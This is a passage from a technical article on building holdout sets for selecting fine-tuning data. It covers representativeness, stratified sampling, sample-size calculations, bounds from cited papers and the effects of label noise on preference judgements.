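Ranking candidates by the first part alone gives the same order as ranking them by the deployment gradient. The remainder $r$ can change that order only if its dot product with the candidates' gradients differs from one candidate to another, which depends on the pool. In the earlier two-parameter example, the deployment gradient was (1, 1) and the holdout gradient was (1, 0.1). Candidates with gradients (1, 1) and (2, 2) score 2 and 4 against deployment and 1.1 and 2.2 against the holdout set, so the order is the same. Candidates with gradients (1, 0) and (0,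 2) score 1 and 2 against deployment but 1 and 0.2 against the holdout set, so the order reverses. A holdout set that ranks one pool correctly may therefore rank another incorrectly.

Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, give a simple case where a difference between the validation and training data does no harm. They trained a network to weight training examples by their effect on a validation set. In one synthetic regression problem, the validation inputs differed from the training inputs only in features that had no effect on the answer, and the learned weights were nearly equal. Irrelevant features are harder to identify in text.

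### Inputs, answers and proportions

Suppose deployment consists of several kinds of case, where kind $k$ has share $p_k$ and mean gradient $g_k$. The holdout set has its own shares $q_k$ and its own estimates $\hat{g}_k$:

$$g_{\text{dep}} = \sum_k p_k\, g_k \qquad\qquad \bar{g} = \sum_k q_k\, \hat{g}_k$$

A holdout set needs inputs similar to those in deployment, the same standard for a good answer, and the right shares. If the inputs or the standard differ, an estimate $\hat{g}_k$ can be inaccurate. A set can meet one of these requirements while failing another.

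The holdout set for a tax helpline assistant could be a random sample of last year's calls, with the answers that clerks gave. It would have realistic inputs in realistic proportions, but if the tax thresholds have changed since, the selector will favour candidates that teach the old ones. Alternatively, tax lecturers could write exam questions with correct, current answers. But exam questions state all the facts, and callers often leave some out. The best reply to a caller may be to ask for the missing facts, and the selector would undervalue candidates that teach the model to do this.

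Realistic inputs without labels can even lower accuracy. Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy tested an image classifier on images from a new source. With a labelled validation set from the old source, it was 86.1% accurate. Adding unlabelled images from the new source to the validation set raised accuracy to 88.3%, but using the unlabelled images alone lowered it to 85.3%. The method can use unlabelled images because part of its objective rewards stable predictions, correct or not.

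The standard can also differ within a single benchmark. Nayak and colleagues' holdout loss depends on the probability of the whole reference response. Most of their tests count exact matches instead, and the programming test checks whether any of ten attempts works. This may be one reason a lower holdout loss did not reliably lead to better test results.

### What selection can and cannot reduce

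The upper bound on test loss introduced earlier, Theorem 6.1 in the same paper, separates the part of the problem that selection can fix from the part it cannot. Let $S$ be the selected set of $B$ examples, $H$ the holdout set of $m$ examples, and $T$ a test set of $n$ examples that stands in for deployment. $L_X$ is the average loss on a set $X$, and $W$ is again the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one set into another. Under certain conditions, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

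$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W(S,H) + W(H,T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \zeta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tilde{\lambda}$$

where $c'$ is any positive constant below $\sqrt{2}$. The terms on the right are as follows:

- $W(S,H)$ is the distance from the selected set to the holdout set. Many selectors try to make it small, directly or indirectly.
- $W(H,T)$ is the distance from the holdout set to the test set.
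- $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the training error. It stays high if the selected examples are noisy or contradict each other.
- The next term covers sample size, with $\zeta = 1/\sqrt{B} + 2/\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{n}$.
- $\tilde{\lambda}$ is the best joint error available. It is the lowest value of $L_S + 2L_H + L_T$ that a single model can reach after training on some $B$ examples from the pool.

The proof first compares the test set with the holdout set, then the holdout set with the selected set. Each comparison adds a distance and a sampling error. The holdout set is in both comparisons, so its size and its loss count twice.

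The joint error is large if the pool lacks the necessary skills. It is also large if the holdout set and deployment call for different answers to the same question, because no model can then do well on both. Nayak and colleagues found that one recent model, Qwen3 4B, scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after fine-tuning on selected data than before. They suggest that the model may have had too little left to learn from the pool, or that test questions may have leaked into its pre-training data.

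Selection can reduce $W(S,H)$ by changing what goes into $S$, but $W(H,T)$ is fixed before selection starts. If the selected data match the holdout set perfectly, they are exactly as far from deployment as the holdout set is.

They may have started out closer. In the earlier example of advice and refusals, the holdout set was 90% advice and deployment was 60%. Suppose that an advice example and a refusal example are always a distance of 1 apart, and that examples of the same kind are identical. A selected set that is half advice then compares with a perfect match as follows:

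| | Half advice | 90% advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the holdout set | 0.4 | 0 |
| Distance from holdout set to deployment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the two, as in the theorem | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Actual distance to deployment | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Matching the holdout set more than halves the sum in the bound but triples the actual distance to deployment. Both can happen because an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises.

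Nayak and colleagues write that the choice of $S$ directly affects only the first distance. But the training error and the joint error, which includes the loss on $S$, also depend on that choice. Minimising the distance alone therefore may not minimise the bound.

### Testing the theorem against real fine-tuning

The theorem assumes a loss of the form $|y - f_\theta(x)|^q$, the gap between a numerical answer and its prediction, raised to a power. The loss must be convex, which requires $q \ge 1$, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires $q \le 1$. Only the absolute error, $q = 1$, meets both conditions. Language models instead train on negative log-likelihood, which does not measure a gap between two numbers and is neither symmetric nor bounded.

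The proof relies on a result about independent random samples, but the selector picks data to resemble the holdout set, so the selected set is not a random sample. The bound also adds distances to losses without a conversion factor, so rescaling the vectors changes the bound.

The holdout set must also have at least $N_0\,\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ examples, where $N_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d'$ is larger than the number of dimensions in which the examples are represented. For 90% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so three dimensions would require more than $20^5 N_0$ examples, or 3.2 million times the constant. The gradient representations have 8,192 dimensions, which would require more than $10^{10{,}660} N_0$ examples. Nayak and colleagues point out that the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, but even ten would require more than $4 \times 10^{15} N_0$. Their holdout sets had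 between 8 and 81 examples.

The bound is uninformative even if we ignore that condition. The experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used 8 holdout examples and 1,319 test examples. With 500 selected examples, the sample-size term alone is about 1.6, so the bound excludes no possible value of a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

### How often a random sample misses a rare case

A simpler calculation does give usable numbers. If a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of deployment, the probability that $m$ random examples include none of it is

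$$(1-p)^m$$

| Holdout examples | Chance of missing a 10% kind | Chance of missing a 1% kind | Chance of missing a 0.1% kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 61% |

As a rule of thumb, a random holdout set needs about $3/p$ examples to bring the risk of missing a single rare kind with share $p$ down to 5%. Deployment usually has many rare kinds. If there are twenty with a 1% share each, a random set of 300 will miss one of them on average, and a random set of 100 will miss about seven.

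If the holdout set has no examples of a kind of task, that kind contributes nothing to the mean gradient, and candidates that teach it score well only if they also help with a task the set does include. Adding one example lets the kind contribute, but gives only a rough idea of what it requires.

### Building the set kind by kind

A developer can avoid leaving rare cases to chance by building the holdout set in strata, that is, sampling each kind separately:

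1. List the kinds of case in deployment, using logs, complaints and the rules the assistant has to follow. For a product that has not launched, the nearest existing service has to stand in.
2. Sample at random within each kind, taking enough examples of the rare ones, and write or check the answers by the current standard.
3. Weight each example by its kind's share of deployment, divided by the number of examples of that kind.
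4. Add rare cases whose failure is costly, and raise their weight in line with the cost.

Suppose 80% of calls to the tax helpline are routine questions, 19% concern penalties and 1% report identity fraud.

| Kind | Share of calls | Expected number in a random 300 | Number in a stratified 300 | Weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 240 | 150 | 0.53% |
| Penalties | 19% | 57 | 100 | 0.19% |
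| Identity fraud | 1% | 3 | 50 | 0.02% |

Using 50 fraud cases instead of three cuts the typical sampling error in the fraud gradient by a factor of about four, but raises the error for routine calls by about a quarter because the holdout set then has fewer of them.

After the third step, fraud still has only 1% of the total weight, so its more accurate gradient hardly changes the scores. This is correct if all failures are equally bad. If a bad answer to a fraud victim does ten times as much harm as a bad answer about deadlines, weighting cases by harm raises fraud's share to about 9%. The holdout set then no longer matches the proportions seen in deployment, but it better reflects what the developer wants to minimise. Alternatively, the developer could put the cases where failure is most harmful in a separate holdout set and select training data using both sets.

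These weights matter only if the selector uses them. A selector that averages gradients can easily use a weighted mean instead. Greedy round-robin gives every holdout example the same number of picks, so the 50 fraud cases would get a sixth of the selection budget unless the developer also adjusts the number of turns. LESS keeps each candidate's highest score across groups, so a group's share of deployment doesn't affect the selection. The in-context method uses only the three nearest holdout examples, so coverage is important but proportions hardly matter.

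The list may be incomplete. One check is to draw another 100 calls at random and see whether each fits a listed kind. If all do, the unlisted kinds probably make up less than 3% of calls, because if their share were larger, a random sample of 100 would miss them less than 5% of the time. Statistical tests may reveal subtler differences between the two sets of inputs.

### Deliberately hard examples

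Some evidence suggests that a holdout set can work better if it is deliberately unlike a random sample. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, compared easy, random and hard validation sets for weighting the training images of a classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier and measured its margin on each image, which is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. They used the images with the lowest margins as the hard set and those with the highest as the easy set. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining images, weighting them to lower the validation loss.

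| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Easy set | Random set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 79.45 | 79.13 | 80.02 | 81.17 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories) | 75.65 | 74.17 | 74.88 | 76.26 |
| ImageNet-100 (a subset) | 86.91 | 86.82 | 87.62 | 87.95 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.32 | 80.22 | 81.35 | 82.23 |
| Aircraft | 80.22 | 80.87 | 80.69 | 81.28 |
| Oxford-IIIT (cats and dogs) | 92.33 | 91.15 | 92.38 | 92.72 |
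| Retina scans | 90.65 | 89.86 | 91.00 | 91.78 |

The hard set performed best every time, beating the random set by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The easy set did worse than no weighting on six of the seven datasets. The random set also did worse than no weighting on ImageNet-1K.

A holdout set of hard examples can still fit the definition of representativeness. When a model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, so an easy example provides almost no information about which candidate training examples would help. Most of the information in a random sample therefore comes from its harder examples, and a hard set has more of them.

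Validating on hard images from a different source also improved accuracy. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and sculptures, as the validation set for a classifier of ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1% on other images from that collection and from 75.65% to 76.14% on photographs. When they added the images to the training data instead, accuracy on the collection rose only to 47.4%, and accuracy on photographs fell to 74.89%.

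When the validation set contained only the most extreme cases, images that the first classifier got wrong, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than with the paper's main method, which learns the split during training.

Wrong labels are the main danger, because any classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled image will rate it as hard. If 5% of labels are wrong and all of those images are among the hardest 10%, half of the hard set is mislabelled. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy acknowledge that picking low-margin images is not competitive when label noise is very high.

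Their validation sets were also large, with 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 13,000 for ImageNet-100. Difficulty is harder to interpret in fine-tuning, where a language model may give a reference answer a low probability just because the wording is unusual. It seems safer to look for hard examples within each kind of case, check their answers by hand and keep some random examples too.

### What a curated set leaves out

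Many holdout sets in fine-tuning research are selected for quality instead. Zhang and colleagues built one from the first 10,000 examples of Alpaca-cleaned, a curated version of the Alpaca instruction data. They filtered UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs with quality ratings, for pairs in which the preferred response scored at least 9 and the rejected one at least 7. They ranked the baking forum's posts by the combined score of their two replies and took the top 1,000.

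These sets gave the selector a clear standard. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of models trained without reweighting. It judged the resulting models' answers closer to the target in 71% to 83% of comparisons on Alpaca, 61% to 66% on UltraFeedback and 63% to 94% on the baking forum. But the Alpaca test set was the last 10,000 examples of the same curated collection, and the baking test set was the next 1,000 posts in the same ranking. The gains therefore show that answers moved closer to the curated standard on questions that had been curated in the same way.

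Filtering by quality affects which questions remain in the set, as well as which answers. The UltraFeedback rule kept 5,147 of 66,282 pairs. These can teach fine distinctions between good answers, but none directly shows a good answer beating a clearly bad one. The filter is also likely to remove questions that models usually answer badly, which may be the ones where better training data would help most. Ranking forum posts by score probably favours popular questions over obscure ones.

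A developer can keep the high standard without losing those questions by correcting poor answers instead of discarding them. Zhang and colleagues say the holdout set could be a part of the training data that a stronger model has corrected. For the tax helpline, that would mean keeping the confused and incomplete calls and writing a good reply to each.

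## How many holdout examples are needed

Writing a good reply to each call takes an expert's time, so the developer of the tax helpline needs to know how many calls are enough. If every reply is correct and the calls are random draws from deployment, sampling noise is the only source of error. Wrong replies would raise the number needed.

The average loss of one finished model over $m$ holdout examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. With $\sigma = 1$, the standard error is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. The average lies within two standard errors of the true loss about 95% of the time.

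Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because a hard example raises both losses. If the two losses have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$, their difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 0.875$ this is 0.5, so the mean difference over 100 examples has a standard error of 0.05.

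### Choosing the best of many

A selector compares many options and keeps the one that looks best, which tends to be one that was lucky in the sample. Take 1,000 training subsets that all produce models exactly as good as some reference model. The measured gain of each subset is then pure error, with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard errors above zero:

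$$\text{apparent gain of the winner} \approx 3.24 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 100 holdout examples, the winning subset appears about 0.16 better than the reference even though it is no better. With 10,000 examples, it appears about 0.016 better. The number of subsets compared matters much less. With 100 examples, the best of ten subsets appears 0.08 better, and the best of a million appears 0.24 better.

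Suppose one of the 1,000 subsets really is better, by 0.05. With 100 holdout examples, comparing it once with the reference gives the right sign 84% of the time. But the selector picks it out of the 1,000 only about 2% of the time, because at least one of the other 999 nearly always scores higher by chance. With 1,000 examples, the selector picks it 47% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

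Finding the single best subset is a harder task than finding a good one. Suppose the true gains vary between subsets, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The expected true gain of the winner, as a share of what a perfect measurement would achieve, is

$$\frac{\text{true gain of the winner}}{\text{best possible gain}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (0.5/\tau)^2/m}}$$

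For $\tau = 0.05$, a perfect measurement would find a subset with a true gain of about 0.16. A real holdout set gives the following:

| Holdout examples | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | over 99% |

With 100 holdout examples, half of the apparent gain is luck, but the selector still gets 71% of the available benefit. A holdout set can therefore be large enough for selecting training data even when it is far too small for measuring how much the selection helped.

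These figures assume independent errors, but subsets from the same pool overlap and produce similar models, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two subsets have correlation $\rho$, the shared part of the error doesn't affect the ranking, and the winner's apparent gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example of 1,000 equally good subsets and 100 holdout examples, a correlation of 0.9 reduces this gain from 0.16 to 0.05. A correlation of 0.99 reduces it to 0.016, the same reduction that a holdout set 100 times larger would give.

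That doesn't make choosing easier, because subsets that produce similar models also differ less in true value. If the true differences shrink by the same factor as the errors, the percentages in the table stay the same.

### The direction of the mean gradient

Gradient-based selectors use the mean holdout gradient $\bar{g}$ instead of training and comparing 1,000 models. With these selectors, the size of the holdout set matters because it affects how closely $\bar{g}$ points in the direction of the deployment gradient $g_{\text{dep}}$.

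The gradient of each holdout example is $g_{\text{dep}}$ plus an error that averages to zero over deployment. Let $s^2$ be the average squared length of that error.

1. Averaging $m$ examples lets the errors partly cancel, so the error in $\bar{g}$ has an average squared length of $s^2/m$. Chen and colleagues use the same model for the mean gradient of a training batch.
2. Gradients have thousands of dimensions or more, and if the error is spread over many of them, it is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The dot product of $\bar{g}$ and $g_{\text{dep}}$ is therefore close to $\lVert g_{\text{dep}} \rVert^2$, and the squared length of $\bar{g}$ is close to $\lVert g_{\text{dep}} \rVert^2 + s^2/m$.
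3. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\bar{g},\, g_{\text{dep}}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/m}}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{\lVert g_{\text{dep}} \rVert}$$

The ratio $r$ compares the noise in one example with the signal that all examples share. It is small for a narrow task, where the examples resemble each other, and larger for a varied one.

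| Holdout examples | Cosine for r = 3 | Cosine for r = 10 | Cosine for r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

This is the same formula as for the best of many subsets, with $r$ in place of $0.5/\tau$. In both cases, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio.

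A cosine of 0.71 means a small training step along the holdout direction lowers the deployment loss 71% as much as an equally long step in the ideal direction. If the candidates' gradients vary equally in all directions, 0.71 is also the correlation between the candidates' scores and the scores the deployment gradient would give them. In a real pool, candidates vary more in some directions than in others, so the correlation is higher than 0.71 if they vary mostly along the deployment gradient and lower if they vary mostly along the holdout gradient's error.

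A developer can estimate $r$ by splitting the holdout set at random into halves and computing the cosine $h$ between their mean gradients. Each half has $m/2$ examples and its own error, so

$$h \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2r^2/m} \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r^2 \approx \frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{1}{h} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the helpline has 200 holdout calls, and the gradients of two halves of 100 have a cosine of 0.4. Then $r^2$ is about 150, and the full set's gradient has a cosine of about 0.76 with the deployment gradient. Reaching a cosine $c$ takes $m = r^2 c^2/(1-c^2)$ examples, which is about 640 for 0.9 and about 1,390 for 0.95. A single split is noisy, so it is better to average over many. Like the similar check in TACS, the estimate covers only chance differences. Rare kinds of case may require a larger set than the formula gives, because a smaller set could contain no examples of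 them.

The formula uses an average noise level, but noise varies a lot between examples. Chen and colleagues found that, because of this variation, the best half of a real fine-tuning batch could give a more accurate mean gradient than the whole batch. In the most uneven batches, the squared error was as little as a third of the whole batch's. In a holdout set, that reduction would be equivalent to tripling the number of examples. However, their result assumes that every example carries the same signal. A call about identity fraud may look noisy only because such calls are rare, and leaving it out would make the mean gradient more stable by removing a kind of case that matters.

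Small holdout sets cause a further problem if their examples are also in the candidate pool. The mean holdout gradient then includes the candidate's own gradient, and the noise they share raises the candidate's score. Chen and colleagues derive this bias for selectors that match a batch to its own mean. Applied to a holdout set, their result implies that such a candidate's score is too high by $s^2/m$ on average. A fresh deployment example would score $\lVert g_{\text{dep}} \rVert^2$ on average, so for $r = 10$ the overlap doubles the average score with 100 holdout examples and multiplies it by 11 with 10 examples. Leaving the candidate out of the mean used to score it removes the bias.

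### Bounds for methods that optimise on the holdout set

Bilevel methods can overfit the holdout set because they lower its loss over many updates. An early analysis of this problem, *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021), bounds the expected gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on the $m$ holdout examples for two ways of choosing the weights.

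One way is random search, which draws $T$ random weightings, trains a model with each and keeps the model with the lowest holdout loss. If the loss always lies between $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{gap} \le (b - a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2m}}$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, with 1,000 weightings and 100 holdout examples, the bound is 0.19. This is close to the 0.16 calculated for the best of 1,000 equal subsets, and as $m$ grows, both shrink at the same rate.

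The other way is to improve one weighting by gradient descent. Each of $T$ outer updates changes the weights after training the model for $K$ inner steps. The bound for this method grows roughly as

$$\frac{T^{\kappa}}{m}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

Ten times as many holdout examples reduce this bound by a factor of ten, compared with about three for random search. But this bound grows much faster with the number of outer updates, and the formula leaves out constants that depend on the number of inner steps, $K$. These constants can multiply the bound by as much as $(1 + \eta\gamma)^{2K}$, where $\eta$ is the inner learning rate and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a $\gamma$ of 1, chosen for illustration, the factor is 2.9 for two inner steps and over $10^{116}$ for 512. The growth with $K$ is only quadratic if the training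 loss is convex, but a neural network's loss is not.

The bound therefore gives some theoretical support to the usual practice of simulating only one or two inner steps. It can't be used to calculate how many holdout examples a language model needs, because the proof requires a bounded loss and an outer learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners don't use such a schedule. The more recent bound by Nayak and colleagues is aimed at fine-tuning data, but its conditions make it just as unsuitable for choosing a number.

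Experiments in the 2021 paper show overfitting to the holdout set. One used 2,000 training images of handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, and 200 holdout images. The gradient method learned a weight for each training image. With many inner and outer steps, the holdout loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Penalising large weights or large model parameters reduced the overfitting in most cases.

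Random search showed no such rise in test loss, but its holdout loss was clearly higher because it had to find 2,000 good weights by chance. In another test, with only four adjustable numbers and two holdout examples, both methods reached a similar holdout loss, but the gradient method had a higher test loss. A more powerful optimiser can therefore be the worse choice when there are very few holdout examples.

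Bao and colleagues also varied the size of the holdout set in the digit task, using ten values between 10 and 1,000. For each size, they took the best of 1,000 random weightings and averaged five runs. The gap between test loss and holdout loss was close to a straight line when plotted against $1/\sqrt{m}$, as the bound for random search predicts. If the line passes through zero, the gap with 1,000 examples is a tenth of the gap with 10. This supports the calculation for the best of many subsets, but it doesn't test the faster $1/m$ rate, because the experiment didn't use the gradient method.

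### The sizes that researchers use

Holdout sets in fine-tuning research range from a handful of examples to 10,000. A single score can depend on far fewer examples than the full set contains.

| Study | Holdout set | Size | Examples behind each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Alpaca-cleaned | 10,000 | 3 nearest |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 5,147 | 3 nearest |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sports questions | 3,000 | 3 nearest |
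| Zhang and colleagues | Baking forum | 1,000 | 3 nearest |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | 1,000 | 3 nearest |
| Jain and colleagues | Instruction data | 1,024 | All 1,024 |
| Xia and colleagues (LESS) | MMLU | 285 | 5 in each of 57 subjects |
| Xia and colleagues (LESS) | BBH | 69 | 3 in each of 23 tasks |
| Xia and colleagues (LESS) | TyDiQA | 9 | 1 in each of 9 languages |
| Chen and colleagues (running GREATS) | Single tasks | 5 per task | 5 |
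| Nayak and colleagues | Five tasks | 8 to 81 | Depends on the rule |

Researchers often test the result on many more examples than they use to guide the selection. Xia and colleagues used nine examples to select data for TyDiQA and 1,713 to test the result. For MMLU, they used 285 to select and 18,721 to test. Jain and colleagues used 1,024 to select and 10,000 to test. The holdout sets are small because researchers assume that examples of the target task are scarce, not because they have calculated that so few are enough.

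Nine examples improved TyDiQA results, even though the table of cosines shows that a single example has a cosine of only 0.10 with the deployment gradient when $r = 10$. The likely explanation is that $r$ is much lower within one language of one benchmark, where every question has the same format and calls for the same skill. The pool also contained very different kinds of task, so the candidates varied a lot in value. In the calculation for the best of many subsets, raising the spread of true values from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the share of the possible benefit that ten examples give from 30% to 95%.

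Five or ten holdout examples can be enough to identify candidate training examples that answer questions from a passage. It takes far more to choose between two good answers to the same question, or to select data for a product that handles many kinds of requests.

LESS also adds some noise by keeping each candidate's highest score across subjects. On MMLU, an irrelevant candidate has 57 chances to resemble one of the subject averages by luck. If the errors are independent, its highest score is on average 2.3 standard errors too high. Dividing a small holdout set into more groups increases this error, because there are more averages to match and each is based on fewer examples.

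In Train on Validation, adding holdout examples can make the scores less accurate unless the learning rate changes too. The method uses a linear approximation that holds only for small changes to the model, and one pass over a larger holdout set changes the model more. Jain and colleagues prove that, for a training loss that is convex near the solution, the approximation error is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon m / u)^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the holdout learning rate as a fraction of the base rate, $m$ is the number of holdout examples, and $u$ is the number of pool examples used to train the base model. Their settings give $(0.1 \times 1{,}024 / 4{,}096)^2$, or about 0.0006. A holdout set ten times as large would raise this to about 0.06, and cutting the holdout learning rate to a tenth would return it to 0.0006.

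The table doesn't show how performance depends on holdout size. Jain and colleagues used 1,024 holdout examples throughout, and Zhang and colleagues used one size per dataset. The 1,000 baking posts led to higher win rates than the 5,147 UltraFeedback pairs in some comparisons, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Jain and colleagues also drew a new holdout set for each of ten runs and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance in any one draw. A developer with only one holdout set can't do this. Repeating the selection with random halves and quarters of the set would show whether the results are still improving at its current size.

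### Three examples per prompt

One finding by Zhang and colleagues is easy to misread as evidence that three holdout examples are enough. The finding concerns how many examples their in-context method puts in each prompt. They compared models trained with one, five and ten against a model trained with the default of three:

| Examples per prompt | Win rate against three per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% |
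| 5 | 48.0% |
| 10 | 46.1% |

A win rate below 50% means the default did better. But the holdout set contained 3,000 sports questions in every case, and the selector searched all of them for the examples nearest to each candidate. A question about tennis and one about swimming would usually get different examples. If the holdout set had contained only three examples, every candidate would have received the same three.

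The comparison shows no benefit from adding a fourth or fifth example to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further examples may be less relevant to the candidate. The result for five examples is also close to a tie. With 3,000 test questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of questions alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained larger models with three random seeds, the win rates had standard deviations of 0.2 to 2 points.

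A larger holdout set helps this method by making it more likely that the three examples behind each score are relevant. The noise in a score doesn't shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it does with gradient averaging, because each score depends on three examples however large the set is. If the examples vary in $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest ones falls roughly as $m^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many examples. Beyond a certain size, adding a few examples on a missing subject should therefore help more than adding many on subjects the set already covers.

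Overlap between the holdout set and the candidate pool is a particular problem for this method. If a holdout example is also a candidate, its nearest neighbour in the holdout set is its own copy, so the prompt contains the answer that the model has to predict. The candidate would then get a very high score whether its answer is good or bad, and a larger holdout set would not prevent this. The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper has no step to exclude the copy, even though their main experiments put the holdout examples in the training data.

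## What errors in the holdout set do

The holdout sizes calculated so far assume that every label is correct. Label noise, meaning wrong or inconsistent answers, can be random, as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. It can also be systematic, meaning that the errors follow a pattern, as when annotators prefer the longer of two answers regardless of content. A larger holdout set can make up for random errors but not for systematic ones.

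The effect of errors also depends on whether they are in the candidate pool or the holdout set. Many experiments on noisy data add errors to the pool but keep the holdout set clean. Their good results are not evidence that selection also tolerates a noisy holdout set.

### Random flips

Suppose each holdout example is a pair of responses with a judgement of which is better, and each judgement is wrong with probability $q$, whatever the pair. A model that ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly agrees with the recorded judgement when both are right or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

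$$a' = a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a$$

When we compare two models, the first $q$ cancels:

$$a'_1 - a'_2 = (1-2q)(a_1 - a_2)$$

If each judgement is flipped with probability $q$, the true difference between two models' scores shrinks by the factor $1-2q$, but the sampling noise hardly changes. The scores differ only on pairs that the models rank differently, and a flipped judgement gives the point to the other model. If the models rank a share $d$ of the $m$ pairs differently and are about equally good, the difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, with or without flips. Making up for the smaller difference therefore takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many pairs.

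The last column below applies this to two models that differ by five points in true accuracy and rank 20% of pairs differently. It gives the number of pairs at which the measured difference equals two standard errors.

| Flip rate | Measured difference | Multiple of pairs needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 1 | 320 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 | 500 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 | 890 |
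| 30% | 2 points | 6.3 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 | 8,000 |

Errors weaken gradient-based selectors by about the same amount at the start of preference training. In DPO, the model begins as a copy of the reference model, so flipping a judgement initially reverses the pair's gradient exactly. Flipping a fraction $q$ of the judgements therefore multiplies the mean gradient by $1-2q$, while the individual gradients keep their length. With 30% flips, a noise-to-signal ratio $r$ of 10 becomes about 25, and the cosine between the holdout and deployment gradients for 100 pairs drops from 0.71 to 0.37. The expected direction stays the same, so a selector with a large enough holdout set would still rank the candidates correctly.

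That changes once the model has learned something. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the better response being the preferred one. A correct judgement pushes $p$ up with a strength proportional to $1-p$, and a flipped one pushes it down with a strength proportional to $p$. The average push is

$$(1-q)(1-p) - q\,p = 1 - q - p$$

With 20% flips, this is zero at $p = 0.8$ and negative above it. On pairs where the model already gives the right answer a probability above 0.8, the holdout set favours candidates that make the model less sure of that answer. Adding more holdout pairs does not remove this effect, even though the flips are random.

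### How noisy preference judgements are

The estimate that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled it from earlier studies. Human judgements on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants, had noise rates of 19 to 37%. The rates were 21 to 37% for reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and 15% to about 41% for AI judges.

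Taken at face value, 20 to 40% noise means that a holdout set needs 2.8 to 25 times as many pairs. But "noise" here means disagreement with a reference judgement, such as an expert's, and the reference can also be wrong. Suppose the annotator and the reference each err independently at rate $q$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate $D = 2q(1-q)$. It follows that

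$$1 - 2D = (1-2q)^2$$

so the multiple is $1/(1-2D)$. For the human judgements on MT-Bench this gives 1.6 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 to 14.8 if the reference is always right. The truth probably lies between the two, and some of the disagreement must come from pairs where both responses are equally good.

Gao and colleagues also tested how noise affects training by using DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on judgements they had corrupted at different rates. They then calculated the win rate of its responses against those of the model before this training. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This noise was in the training pairs, so the results apply to a noisy pool. A holdout set taken from such a dataset has the same errors unless someone corrects them.

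### When noisy labels still rank models correctly

The shrinking factor $1-2q$ is the two-class case of a general formula. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give it for a classifier with $c$ classes and a noise rate $\eta$:

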